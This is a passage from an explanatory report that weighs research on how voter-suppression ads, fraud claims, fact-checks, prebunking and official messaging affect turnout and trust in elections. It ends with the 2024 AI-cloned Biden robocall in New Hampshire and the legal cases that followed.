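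The researchers classified 59,771 of the ads as voter suppression. None of the sponsors had reported their campaigning to the Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance, or to the tax authorities. Of the four types of ad, only the one the researchers call deception resembles a false voting instruction. The other types urged people to boycott the election, promoted a third-party candidate, or attacked the candidate the recipient was likely to support.

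In one boycott ad, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation posing as a Black American group, told readers "Don't go to vote." Such an ad can lower turnout without any false statement about how officials run elections. The main estimate combines all four types, so it does not isolate the effect of false voting instructions.

The sponsors aimed these ads mostly at non-White people in closely contested states. *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, an article from the lead researcher's university, UW–Madison, reports that these people received four times as many of the ads as their White neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as White people in White-majority counties of states that were not close.

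#### How the matching worked

People who saw the ads differed from people who did not, so a simple comparison of turnout could not have separated the effect of the ads from the effect of those differences. Kim and colleagues first paired exposed people with unexposed people who were identical on 35 characteristics, including race, income, education, party, candidate preference and past voting. Turnout was 5.7 percentage points lower among the exposed members of these pairs, but few people had an exact match, and the researchers considered the sample too small.

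The main estimate uses entropy balancing, which keeps everyone in the analysis. It gives each unexposed person a weight, so some count for more than one person and others for less. If 40% of the exposed group but only 20% of the unexposed group is non-White, the non-White people in the unexposed group count for more, so that they also make up 40% of their group. The weights balance all 35 characteristics at once.

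After this adjustment, turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen the ads and 67.75% among people who had not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 3.2 points). The "1.9%" in the published summaries is this difference in percentage points. Relative to the unexposed group's turnout, the fall is 2.7%.

Kim and colleagues told journalists that the difference was equivalent to 4.7 million lost votes. That is 1.9% of roughly 250 million Americans of voting age, so the figure would be right only if every adult had seen the ads. If a fifth of them had, the same estimate would imply fewer than a million lost votes.

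#### What matching cannot rule out

Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, found that people who saw the ads were less likely to vote than people who did not. This does not show that the ads caused the difference, because entropy balancing removes only the differences between the two groups that the researchers measured.

Advertisers and Facebook's software determine who sees each ad, using information about people's interests and behaviour that the researchers did not have. This targeting could bias the results even if, as Kim and colleagues argue, self-selection is not a problem because people do not choose which ads they see. Someone who had become disgusted with both candidates by October 2016 might have received more boycott ads and also been less likely to vote anyway. Data on that person's party, education and past voting would not reveal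 the change.

The researchers checked for such hidden differences by repeating the analysis with turnout in 2012, which ads from 2016 cannot have affected, and found little sign of a false effect. This helps to rule out long-standing differences in voting habits but not a change of mood during the 2016 campaign. They also calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to be implausibly strong to explain their result. However, what counts as implausible is a matter of judgement, and they advise caution about cause and effect.

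The result also depends on the comparison group. The difference was no longer significant when Kim and colleagues compared the exposed people only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen no political ads. Smaller groups give less precise estimates, so neither result shows that the suppression ads were harmless. But seeing other political ads was associated with higher turnout, so some of the 1.86-point difference may come from ads that encouraged people in the unexposed group to vote, rather than from ads that kept the exposed group at home.

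The turnout figures are partly estimates. A person who is missing from the voting records may not have voted, or the companies may have failed to find their record. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate turnout in these cases.

#### The 14% figure

Kim and colleagues also reported that turnout was 14.2 points lower among the people the ads targeted most. They compared non-White people who saw the ads and lived in majority-non-White counties of battleground states with White people who did not see them and lived in White-majority counties elsewhere. These groups differ in race and location as well as exposure, so the gap does not measure the effect of the ads. Nationally, White turnout was already about 12 points higher than non-White turnout.

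A fairer comparison, between exposed and unexposed non-White people in the same kind of county, gives an even larger gap of 17.3 points. The researchers acknowledge that some of their subgroup estimates have wide confidence intervals, although they report better precision from analysing the subgroups separately. Even so, 17 points would be an extraordinary effect for online advertising. In the experiments that Cornwall and Kessler review, automated calls and mass emails encouraging people to vote had no significant effect on turnout.

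Most of the 17 points probably reflects chance or differences the matching missed, though ads may well affect the people they target more than they affect the average person, as Kim and colleagues argue.

### Georgia, January 2021: fraud claims before a runoff

Trump's claims after the 2020 election offer a more direct test of whether fraud claims discourage voters, because Georgia voted again nine weeks later. Neither of its Senate races had produced a majority in November, so both went to runoffs on 5 January that would decide which party controlled the Senate. Between the two elections, Trump told Georgia's voters that Democrats had stolen the presidential election.

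Georgia Republicans' confidence "plummeted" after the party's losses, according to Hood and McKee (2025). Some regular voters sounded less certain about voting again. Connecticut Public (2020) quoted a Trump supporter at a rally outside the state Capitol who had "always voted" but now wanted "to know what's going on". Democrats won both of Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021.

#### Twitter users and their voting records

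Almost everyone in Georgia had heard the fraud claims, so *Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout in the 2021 Georgia runoff election* (Green, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) compared people by how they had responded to the claims rather than by whether they had heard them. The study linked 45,431 Twitter users to Georgia voting records and focused on 7,324 who had liked or retweeted posts both before and after the November election. Of these, 558 had liked or retweeted posts about fraud from accounts that promoted the claims, and 1,071 had liked or retweeted posts about fraud from accounts that debunked them.

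The researchers measured how each person's turnout changed between November and January. They adjusted for race, gender, voting history since 2008, Twitter activity and engagement with Trump's own tweets. In some versions of the analysis, they also adjusted for likely party.

People who had endorsed fraud claims were not significantly less likely to vote in the runoff than similar users. The best estimate is a drop of about 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 4.4 points to a rise of 1.4. A study this imprecise would usually detect only changes of about 4 points or more, so it could easily have missed a real drop of 1 or 2 points. People who had endorsed the claims especially often were slightly less likely to vote, a difference of borderline significance. Those who had endorsed debunking posts were 2.4 points more likely to vote than similar users.

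Liking a post is a sign of conviction, not a measure of exposure. The comparison group probably included many people who believed the claims but never said so on Twitter, which would make the difference look smaller. The difference could also overstate the claims' effect, because people who promoted them may have cared more about Trump than about his party and may have lost interest once he was no longer on the ballot. Adjusting for engagement with his tweets only partly corrects for this.

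#### Trump supporters across the state

Fraga, Peskowitz and Szewczyk (2025), in *Can Elite Allegations of Election Fraud Demobilize Supporters?*, studied Georgia's voters as a whole. The state's voter file does not record opinions of Trump, so the researchers used survey data to estimate how those opinions varied with demographic characteristics, then predicted which voters were likely to support him. Dolan (2024), in *Trump's election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout*, reports that the file contains more than 7.6 million registered voters.

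Between November and January, turnout fell by 1.7 percentage points more among likely Trump supporters than among other voters. It fell by an additional 0.7 to 1.3 points in Georgia precincts where Trump was more popular. In the next Senate runoff, in December 2022, the gap between Trump supporters and other voters was less than one point. Fraga and colleagues call the effects "modest and short lived".

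A modest effect could still have mattered in a race this close. If half of Georgia's 7.6 million registered voters were Trump supporters, 1.7 points would amount to about 65,000 votes, and Jon Ossoff, one of the two Democrats, won by about 55,000. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the 1.7 points are a difference between two groups. Unusually high turnout among Trump's opponents could have produced the same gap even if his supporters had voted at their usual rate. Green and colleagues' finding about people who debunked the claims suggests that opponents' higher turnout explains part of the gap.

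#### Other reasons for the fall

Fraga and colleagues' design cannot separate the effect of fraud claims from that of other things that changed for Trump supporters between the two elections, such as disappointment at losing and tiredness after a long campaign. Attributing the fall in turnout to fraud claims assumes that, without them, Trump supporters' turnout would have fallen no more than other people's.

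Georgia's 2008 Senate runoff, held a month after Barack Obama won the presidency, is some evidence against disappointment as the main reason. Green and colleagues point out that the Republican senator, Saxby Chambliss, led by 3 points in the first round and won the runoff by almost 15. This is a single election, with a different president-elect and different candidates, but it shows that a national defeat does not always keep Georgia's Republicans at home.

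The smaller gap in 2022 is harder to interpret. Peskowitz told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Trump and his allies were no longer making the same high-profile claims about a stolen election, and that candidates' statements affect turnout only briefly. Yet disappointment over 2020 would also have faded by then. Trump was not on the ballot in either runoff, so his absence alone does not explain why the gap was wider in 2021.

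The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that turnout fell most in northwest and south Georgia, where Trump had held rallies. At those rallies he repeated his fraud claims but also urged people to vote for the Republican senators. Even if the rallies affected turnout, the geographic pattern cannot show which message people acted on.

### Misdirection and discouragement

False voting instructions keep people who intend to vote from voting by sending them to the wrong place or on the wrong day. The Narwhal describes how this happened to a resident of Guelph, Ontario, named McCullough, whose partner received one of the 2011 calls and passed on the information. McCullough later recalled being "angry with myself for believing the message". If anything, the deception relied on trust, since the callers pretended to be the election agency, and it did not depend on any doubt about the election.

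Discouraged voters know where and when to vote but decide not to, and losing faith in the count is only one possible reason. Fraga told the Atlanta newspaper that some of Trump's strongest supporters may have stayed home because they thought the Republican senators were not doing enough to back his claims. A 39-year-old woman from northwest Georgia told the paper that nobody had been worth voting for: "They're all crooked in my opinion." More trust in the vote count might not have persuaded people like her to vote.

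Fraud claims can also make people angry enough to vote. Green and colleagues suggest that this could happen both to people who believe the claims and to those who feel attacked by them. In Georgia, only the second group showed signs of it. A false polling date has no obvious way of raising turnout, unless people discover the deception in time and resent it.

Many people who distrust election results still vote. MPR News' *AP VoteCast* (2021) reports on a survey of more than 3,600 voters in the Georgia runoffs. About nine in ten of those who backed the Republicans lacked confidence in the November count, and half had no confidence in it at all. Yet they voted again two months later. Many of them may have distrusted the overall count but trusted officials to handle their own ballot. The Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Confidence in Georgia's 2020-21 Elections* (2021) found that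 83% of Georgia voters polled that January were confident about their own vote.

The link between confidence and turnout may be weak. States United estimated that turnout would rise by 3 percentage points if every American had the highest level of confidence in their own vote. The four fraud tweets in the 2018 experiment lowered confidence by about 0.15 standard deviations. If the States United scenario amounts to an average rise of about one standard deviation, and the relationship is causal, the tweets would lower turnout by roughly half a percentage point or slightly less. A randomised trial would need roughly 175,000 people in each of two groups to detect an effect that small.

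The share of Republican voters in Georgia with no confidence at all was about five times as high in January as in November, a shift of about 1.3 SD if confidence follows a bell curve. At the rate implied by States United's figures, turnout among them should have fallen by nearly 4 points. Fraga and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 points is less than half of that, even though it includes every other reason Trump supporters had for staying home. Anger may have offset some of the discouragement, or the link between confidence and turnout may be weaker than those figures suggest.

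False voting instructions and fraud claims also tend to affect different voters. Someone who sends out false polling locations can choose who receives them, and in Canada the callers apparently chose people who had said they would not vote Conservative. A politician who alleges fraud mostly persuades his own supporters, as in the experiments on Trump's tweets, and so risks lowering his own side's turnout. An outside group that wants to hurt one party therefore has more to gain from false instructions or calls for a boycott than from fraud claims.

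A fraud claim also needs a longer-lasting effect than a false instruction, because it has to keep people discouraged until polling day, which may be months away. A false instruction that arrives the night before an election has to be believable for only one day. In Georgia, even weeks of repetition by a president produced only a possible fall of 1.7 points.

AI systems could be used for either purpose. The fake Joe Biden call in New Hampshire in 2024 urged Democrats to save their vote for November, and researchers have since tested chatbots that argue against voting. To measure how such messages affect turnout, researchers would need to know who received them, and they never knew this in Canada.

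## Corrections and advance warnings in the United States and Brazil

If false claims lower voter confidence, accurate information might restore it, whether a person or an AI made the claims. The 2018 experiment with fraud tweets was too small to show how much fact-checks help. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three later experiments on corrections and prebunking. Corrections rebut a false claim after people may have encountered it, while prebunking gives people the facts beforehand, sometimes with a warning.

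### What participants read

The corrections quoted people speaking against their own side's interest. American participants read that Republican governors had certified Joe Biden's 2020 victory, that Republican judges had rejected Donald Trump's lawsuits, and that Trump's own attorney general had found no evidence of widespread fraud. Sceptical readers have less reason to suspect a political motive when a Republican says that a Democrat won.

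In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva after repeatedly claiming, without evidence, that the country's voting machines were insecure. Three of the four Brazilian articles quoted Bolsonaro's allies, including his eldest son, accepting the result, and the fourth quoted international observers.

The prebunking articles explained how officials secure elections. The American ones came from the "Rumor vs. Reality" web page of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and covered mail ballots, drop boxes, the certification of voting systems and the upkeep of voter lists. The Brazilian ones came from the Superior Electoral Court and covered software reviews, protection against hackers, poll workers' security measures and audits of the count. Each article set out a rumour and the facts that rebut it, and most versions opened with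 a warning that politically motivated groups were trying to confuse voters.

A comparison group read about cooking sauces, hiking and similar subjects. Participants had to stay on each article for at least ten seconds, and those who failed a question about it had to read it again, up to twice. The results therefore show how the messages affect people who actually read them.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not show anyone a false claim without rebutting it. They assumed most participants had already heard many fraud claims. The experiments can show whether facts raise confidence among such people, but not whether those facts would protect them from a new claim the next day. The 2024 video experiment came closer to testing protection, because one group watched a video about election security and then Trump alleging fraud.

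The researchers surveyed 3,772 Americans just before the 2022 midterms, 2,030 of them again in January 2023, and 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023. The table gives the percentage of each group who held each belief after reading. People count as "confident" if their average answer about the vote count was above the midpoint of the scale.

| Survey and belief | Comparison group | Statements against own side | Facts with warning | Facts without warning |
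|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2022: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 | not tested |
| Brazil 2023: confident in 2022 count | 56.6 | 64.2 | 63.4 | not tested |
| Brazil 2023: confident in 2026 count | 58.1 | 63.7 | 62.9 | not tested |
| Brazil 2023: false statements are accurate | 29.4 | 27.3 | 23.6 | not tested |
| US 2023: confident in 2022 count | 86.8 | not tested | 87.1 | 86.8 |
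| US 2023: confident in 2024 count | 84.5 | not tested | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| US 2023: false statements are accurate | 19.5 | not tested | 12.3 | 10.6 |

### United States, before the 2022 midterms

Both messages immediately raised Americans' confidence in the 2020 count and lowered their estimates of how much fraud occurred that year. Only prebunking also raised confidence in the upcoming 2022 count. That makes sense, because checks on mail ballots and voter lists apply in every election, while a judge's rejection of a lawsuit in 2020 is weak evidence about an election two years later.

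The statements from Republicans were about whether Biden had rightfully won, and they increased acceptance of his victory more than prebunking did. Among Republicans, the share who accepted it rose from 32.5% to 43.8% after the statements, compared with 38.5% after prebunking. This is a belief about one result rather than voter confidence, but confidence in the 2020 count also rose more among Republicans and Trump supporters than among other participants. Many of the others could not score any higher, as 46% of all participants had the highest possible confidence score before reading anything.

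The researchers interviewed 2,896 of the participants again in December and 2,030 in January, and could no longer detect the initial gains in confidence. Prebunking had a more lasting effect on beliefs about fraud. In December, people who had read the prebunking text still thought fraud in 2020 was less common than the comparison group did. In the follow-up interviews they also gave lower estimates of how many seats in the House of Representatives fraud had decided, although the groups had not differed significantly on this at first.

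These results leave open whether the gains in confidence faded within weeks or partly survived. None of the later estimates differed significantly from the original ones, but by January the sample had shrunk by almost half, which raises the minimum detectable effect by more than a third.

### Brazil, after the 2022 election

The researchers surveyed Brazilians in late February 2023, only seven weeks after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the Congress building in Brasília. Both messages still raised confidence in the 2022 count and in the next national election. If confidence follows a bell curve, the rise for 2022 was a little under 0.2 SD, slightly more than the fall that four fraud tweets caused among Americans in 2018. Among the third of participants who felt warmest towards Bolsonaro, the share confident in the 2022 count rose from 20% to about 28% after either message.

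Prebunking also made people think that fraud was less common and decided fewer seats, in both the past and the future election. The statements from Bolsonaro's allies changed only one of these four beliefs, the number of seats decided by fraud in 2022. Carey and colleagues conclude that prebunking was the more effective message in Brazil. The evidence for this is clearer for beliefs about fraud than for voter confidence, since the share of confident people was slightly higher after the allies' statements than after prebunking.

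The researchers suggest that the allies' statements were less compelling than the American ones because the allies made them right after the election. The American articles could cite finished court cases and a detailed report by senior Republicans. The Brazilian participants were also better educated and wealthier than the population, and the researchers did not interview them again, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

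### Facts with and without the warning

Some psychologists think the warning is the most important part of prebunking. They compare it to a vaccination and argue that people who expect someone to mislead them feel threatened, pay closer attention to the facts and resist the false claim when they encounter it. In January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested this idea on their American panel, using a new set of rumours. One group read the facts with the warning, another read them without it, and the comparison group read unrelated articles.

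Without the warning, the facts raised confidence in the 2024 election and reduced all four measures of belief in fraud, but did not detectably change confidence in the 2022 count. With the warning, they had no significant effect on any of these six measures.

The results do not show that the warning made the message ineffective. When the researchers compared the two versions directly, they found a significant difference on only one of the six measures. The two groups combined also differed significantly from the comparison group on only one measure. The share of people who were confident in the 2024 count was highest among those who had read the warning.

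The evidence on factual knowledge is much stronger. The share of people who believed false statements about elections fell from 19.5% to 12.3% with the warning and to 10.6% without it. Among Republicans, it fell from 41.3% to 24.4% with the warning and to 19.7% without it. In an exploratory analysis, the warning significantly weakened the effect on Republicans' belief in false claims. Carey and colleagues think the warning may have made Republicans suspicious, because most of them regard fact-checkers as biased.

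The experiment therefore suggests that prebunking works by teaching people something and does not need to put them on their guard. In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, attributes the effect to facts about election security that were new to readers. Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist not involved in the research, draws the same conclusion in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*.

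The experiment cannot show what a warning does by itself because no group read a warning without facts. The version without the warning also left out an introductory article about false rumours, so the two groups differed in more than the warning.

The gains in knowledge also had little effect on confidence. Belief in false statements fell by 7 to 9 percentage points, while the share of people confident in the 2024 count rose by only 1 or 2, partly because about half of the participants already had the highest possible confidence score. But people can also give up a false belief without trusting elections more, as the same researchers found when they tested a fact-check of a single fraud claim.

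### The narrow reach of a single fact-check

Republican Kari Lake narrowly lost the 2022 election for governor of Arizona to Democrat Katie Hobbs. Ballot printers had malfunctioned on election day in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and Lake and her allies falsely claimed that this was a plot to suppress votes in conservative areas. For *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues showed a fact-check of this claim to half of the 2,896 people in the December wave of their American panel. The other half read about birdwatching.

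Reading the fact-check reduced belief that the printer problems had affected only conservative areas by 0.27 points on a four-point scale, or about 0.26 SD. Belief that Hobbs had won through fraud fell by only 0.06 points, perhaps because more than half of the comparison group already strongly rejected that claim. About a month later, the effect on the printer claim had shrunk to 0.11 points but was still significant, while the effect on beliefs about Hobbs's victory was no longer detectable.

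The fact-check did not measurably raise confidence in the national vote count. For the 2022 count, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.056 points to a rise of 0.008 points on a four-point scale. This result is much more informative than the null result for fact-checks in 2018, because it rules out all but a trivial gain. The fact-check also did not measurably change estimates of how much fraud had occurred nationwide.

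One explanation is that the evidence is weak, even for a perfectly rational reader. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 60% chance that fraud is widespread. She expects any particular accusation to be false 80% of the time if fraud is widespread and 95% of the time if it is not. When she learns that the Arizona accusation is false, the chance she should give to widespread fraud becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.56.

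Her suspicion falls by only four percentage points because false accusations are common in either case. The fact-check also changed only some readers' minds about Arizona, so the average effect on all readers would be even smaller.

Carey, Chun and colleagues also suggest that many people never connect facts about printers in Phoenix with their view of national elections. When asked about national elections, they may draw on a general impression or party loyalty instead. Other readers may accept a fact but explain it without changing their wider view. For example, a Lake supporter could decide that the printers really did fail everywhere and that the cheating must have happened some other way.

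The Arizona election may also have seemed unimportant to people in other states, and a fact-check of a more famous claim might have had a wider effect. Bailard, Porter and Gross had earlier tested six fact-checks of Trump's claims about the 2020 election, some about particular states and some about the whole country. Carey, Chun and colleagues report that these fact-checks raised confidence in that election, but Michael Stagnaro and colleagues note in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* that they did not raise it among Republicans.

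If confidence responds mainly to a message's subject, describing safeguards that apply to every election should raise general confidence more than rebutting one story. The effect of false claims may be similarly limited. A fabricated video of one polling station might persuade people that something went wrong there but barely change their view of the national count. None of these experiments tested that, and a fabricated scandal might affect general attitudes more easily than a rebuttal does.

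### Videos from election officials

Experiments with real videos from election offices also suggest that the effect of a message depends on its subject. For *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?*, Gaudette, Hill and colleagues (2025) surveyed 8,338 Americans between 17 and 27 November 2022, just after the midterms. People in Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County watched either a short video about elections where they lived or a car advertisement. One of the election videos simply explained how to vote in person in Georgia.

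The local videos raised trust in the accuracy and integrity of elections in the viewer's own state by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, this gain is 0.13 SD, nearly as large as the drop caused by four tweets alleging fraud in 2018. The gains ranged from 0.07 points in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas. Trust in other states' elections rose by only 0.04 points.

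The researchers point out that 0.12 points is about a fifth of the initial gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans. This comparison only indicates the size of the effect. In the paper's 2023 draft, Gaudette, Hill and colleagues explain that the gap itself hardly changes, because people in every party become more trusting.

In a second experiment, participants from across the country watched a video about elections in Virginia or Maricopa County, or an insurance advertisement. This time, the election videos raised trust in other states' elections by 0.047 points and trust in participants' own state's elections by only 0.008 points. This difference makes it less likely that participants were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they would then probably have reported more trust on both questions.

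The 2023 draft also reports no significant differences between Republicans and Democrats in this second experiment. The estimates are too imprecise to show that both groups responded equally, but they are evidence against the idea that only Democrats responded.

Boudreau and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in October 2024, when they showed people across the country a video of Stephen Richer, then the official in charge of Maricopa County's voter records, explaining how the county protects its elections. The video was either a television interview or an advertisement with almost the same script. Both versions raised confidence in Maricopa's count by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale but barely affected trust in state or national elections.

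Officials' videos may work by telling people things they did not know. Gaudette and colleagues cite a survey by Charles Stewart in which only 15% of voters knew that officials verify signatures, although 64% said such checks would make them more confident. In the experiment with out-of-state videos, the detailed one from Maricopa County seemed to reduce belief in fraud more than the patriotic one from Virginia, but the evidence for this difference was weak. In *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?*, Grossmann discusses Gaudette's later work, which found that even a basic fact can help, such as that voting machines are not connected to the internet.

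The videos did not make people more likely to say they would vote in 2024, which disappointed the election officials who had worked with the researchers. Field experiments that used voting records have not found an increase in turnout either. For the 2020 election, Biggers and colleagues mailed Californians information about ballot tracking and other protections, but turnout did not measurably rise (*Can addressing integrity concerns about mail balloting increase turnout?*).

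Reassuring voters might slightly reduce turnout. Before the 2022 midterms, Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, told some of the 14,000 voters in their study that both parties oversee elections. The message raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey think that people who trusted the process more may have felt less need to take part. If the two groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 points or more, so the fall in turnout needs confirmation. Even so, none of these studies suggests that raising confidence leads many more people to vote.

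### One message among many

Nathan Walter, a communications scholar at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that he doubts "just one message in a sea of misinformation" can make up for what people see on social media and cable television.

Americans in these experiments had heard false claims about the 2020 election for two years before they read about election security, and the messages still raised their confidence. The effects were often larger among people who had believed more of the claims. This is good evidence that earlier misinformation does not make people unreachable, but it does not show that the messages still work when people hear new false claims afterwards. In the American panel, the gains in confidence were undetectable within two months, and the effect of the 2024 security video was undetectable after one week.

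Another approach is to give people much more information. Four days before the 2024 presidential election, Stagnaro and colleagues began an experiment with 871 conservative Republicans. One group worked through about 24 illustrated lessons on election security and on fraud claims from both parties, with an AI tutor to explain the material. The other group had equally long lessons on the branches of government. The researchers rewarded both groups for learning the facts and told them they would earn nothing for changing their beliefs.

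General confidence in American elections rose by 0.64 SD, or nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and by 0.92 SD among people who had started below the midpoint. Participants also expected the coming election to be more honest, although the lessons had not discussed it. The effects were still present two weeks later, after Trump had won. His victory probably raised confidence in both groups, but it cannot easily explain why those who had studied election security remained more confident than the others.

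The average gain in general confidence is about twice the gain from Richer's videos. That gain was the largest from any of the officials' videos, and it concerned only one county. The result is strong evidence that confidence can change despite partisan loyalty. People who learned more, according to a test at the end, also gained more confidence. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person learned, so this does not prove that learning caused the change. In practice, few sceptical voters would take a course on election administration unless someone paid them.

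A 2024 campaign in the Houston area tested whether repeated messages work when voters are free to ignore them. Scimex reports that Thad Kousser and colleagues studied about 148,000 voters whom a computer model had identified as conservatives likely to distrust election officials. From late September until the election, a random half of them received online videos, text messages, cable television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. Turnout did not rise. A survey of about 6,400 voters a month into the campaign found no improvement in general confidence or in beliefs about illegal voting by non-citizens, although trust in voting by mail may have risen slightly.

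This is the best evidence for Walter's objection, and it comes from the state where officials' videos had worked best in the survey experiments. The study was also fairly precise, with 3,200 people in each group, enough to usually detect an average change in confidence of 0.07 SD. But that average includes everyone the campaign targeted, and many of them may have ignored the material. If a quarter of them took it in and gained 0.15 SD, the average would rise by less than 0.04 SD, which the researchers would probably have missed. The messages may therefore have raised confidence among people who paid attention without changing the group average much.

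Cao and Athey found a 5-point gain in trust, which suggests that messages can sometimes work outside a survey experiment. Carey and colleagues add that facts about procedures stay valid from one election to the next, so election offices can reuse them. Lack of material is unlikely to be the main obstacle, especially since Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) have tested AI-written prebunking.

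Finding a trusted messenger may be harder. The Trump administration has removed the CISA web page that supplied the facts for the American experiments. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told Scientific American that the federal government is no longer a good-faith participant in ensuring fair elections. State and local officials could do much of the work instead. In Gaudette and colleagues' national survey, 50% of people said they trusted these officials to judge whether elections are fair, more than twice the share who trusted Fox News, CNN or their own party's leaders.

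## The fake Biden call in New Hampshire and later AI fakes in real elections

People who want to mislead voters also need a trusted messenger, and AI lets them imitate one. The best-documented case is a recorded phone call that thousands of people in New Hampshire received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. The voice sounded like President Joe Biden's, but he had not recorded the message.

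### What the call said and who sent it

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, reconstructed the operation from emails, text messages and interviews in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). The fake Biden voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in the Republican primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey", one of Biden's favourite expressions. It urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election" and ended its appeal with "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

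Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November. The FCC concluded that the message falsely told people they could not vote in both elections, which would make it a false voting instruction. A more lenient listener might have heard only bad tactical advice. Either way, the call did not allege fraud or give anyone a reason to doubt the vote count.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. He had done some work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination, but said he acted alone. He emailed the script to a street magician at 8:57 on Saturday morning and by 10:13 had two recordings made with ElevenLabs voice-cloning software. The magician received $150.

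Kramer also had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was then running a campaign to get voters to write in Biden's name because it was not printed on the ballot. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number.

Two weeks later, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) cited an estimate by Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, that 5,000 to 25,000 calls were made. The company that placed the calls later reported 9,581, which is the best figure available. It doesn't show how many people listened, because the company played the recording to answering machines as well as to people who picked up.

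Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 p.m., and at about 6:17 a recipient called the number displayed and reached the former party chair. The former chair received ten more calls from strangers by about 8 p.m. One woman said she had received a call from President Biden and wanted to be taken off the list. The former chair alerted the state's attorney general on Monday morning. Journalists reported the story and the White House confirmed that the call was fake before the polls opened on Tuesday.

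Investigators had traced the calls to a Texas company, Life Corporation, by 6 February. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later. He said he had wanted to prompt rules on AI.

### Fines, an acquittal and a civil judgment

In May 2024 prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 counts of voter suppression and 13 of impersonating a candidate, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). A jury acquitted him in June 2025, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

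The FCC had already fined him $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was so serious. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried many of the calls, settled for $1 million.

The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and three voters who had received the call also sued Kramer in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. He did not respond, so the court treated their factual allegations as true without a trial. The court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter and an injunction against similar calls, and a judge approved it in an *Order* (2025) that November. Kramer told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay the $22,500 total. He has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

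None of these proceedings had to establish whether the call kept anyone from voting. New Hampshire's voter suppression law covers attempts, as does the section of the federal Voting Rights Act that the plaintiffs relied on, and the FCC needed to show only that Kramer intended to deceive or harm people. So neither the acquittal nor the fine is evidence of whether the call worked.

### How many votes the call could have cost

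Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the call's effect on turnout or on recipients' trust in elections. The three voters who sued all realised that the speaker was not Biden, and all voted, but people who join a lawsuit over a fake call are unlikely to be typical of those who received it. Kramer denied reducing turnout and pointed out to reporters that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024), but the wide margin shows only that the call did not change the winner.

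Suppose each call lowered the recipient's chance of voting by three percentage points, and each went to a different person. Then

votes lost = 9,581 × 0.03 ≈ 287.

If turnout dropped three points among recipients, Nomorobo's range of 5,000 to 25,000 calls would mean a loss of 150 to 750 votes. This assumption is much more modest than the Canadian estimate of a three-point drop across whole districts.

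A loss of 287 votes would be too small to detect in the statewide total. Nearly 318,000 people voted in the Republican primary, according to the Concord Monitor's *Voter turnout beats record in NH GOP primary* (2024), and more than 79,000 wrote in Biden's name, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024). The loss would be 0.07% of the roughly 397,000 votes cast by those two groups alone, and 0.4% of Biden's write-in votes.

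To detect the call's effect on turnout, a researcher would need to predict turnout without the call to within a few hundred votes. Earlier primaries are little help because the 2020 Democratic contest drew more than 298,000 voters to a crowded field, whereas in 2024 the sitting president was not on the printed ballot. If each of the 9,581 calls had kept one person from voting, total turnout would have been only about 2% lower, a drop that an uncompetitive Democratic race could easily explain. Local results would not help much either, since the 13 recipients named in the criminal charges lived in four counties.

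### Matching the call list to voting records

Individual voting records could be used to estimate the call's effect on turnout, which the totals cannot show. Kramer emailed the calling company a file of names and phone numbers, whose title described them as Democratic voters from the February 2020 primary. With that list and the log of completed calls, a researcher could look up each person in the state's voting records and compare their turnout in January 2024 with that of other 2020 Democratic primary voters who received no call.

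With 9,581 people in each group and turnout near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 9,581) ≈ 0.0072,

or 0.72 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, about two points, so the study would almost certainly detect a fall of three. A larger comparison group would bring the minimum down to about 1.4 points.

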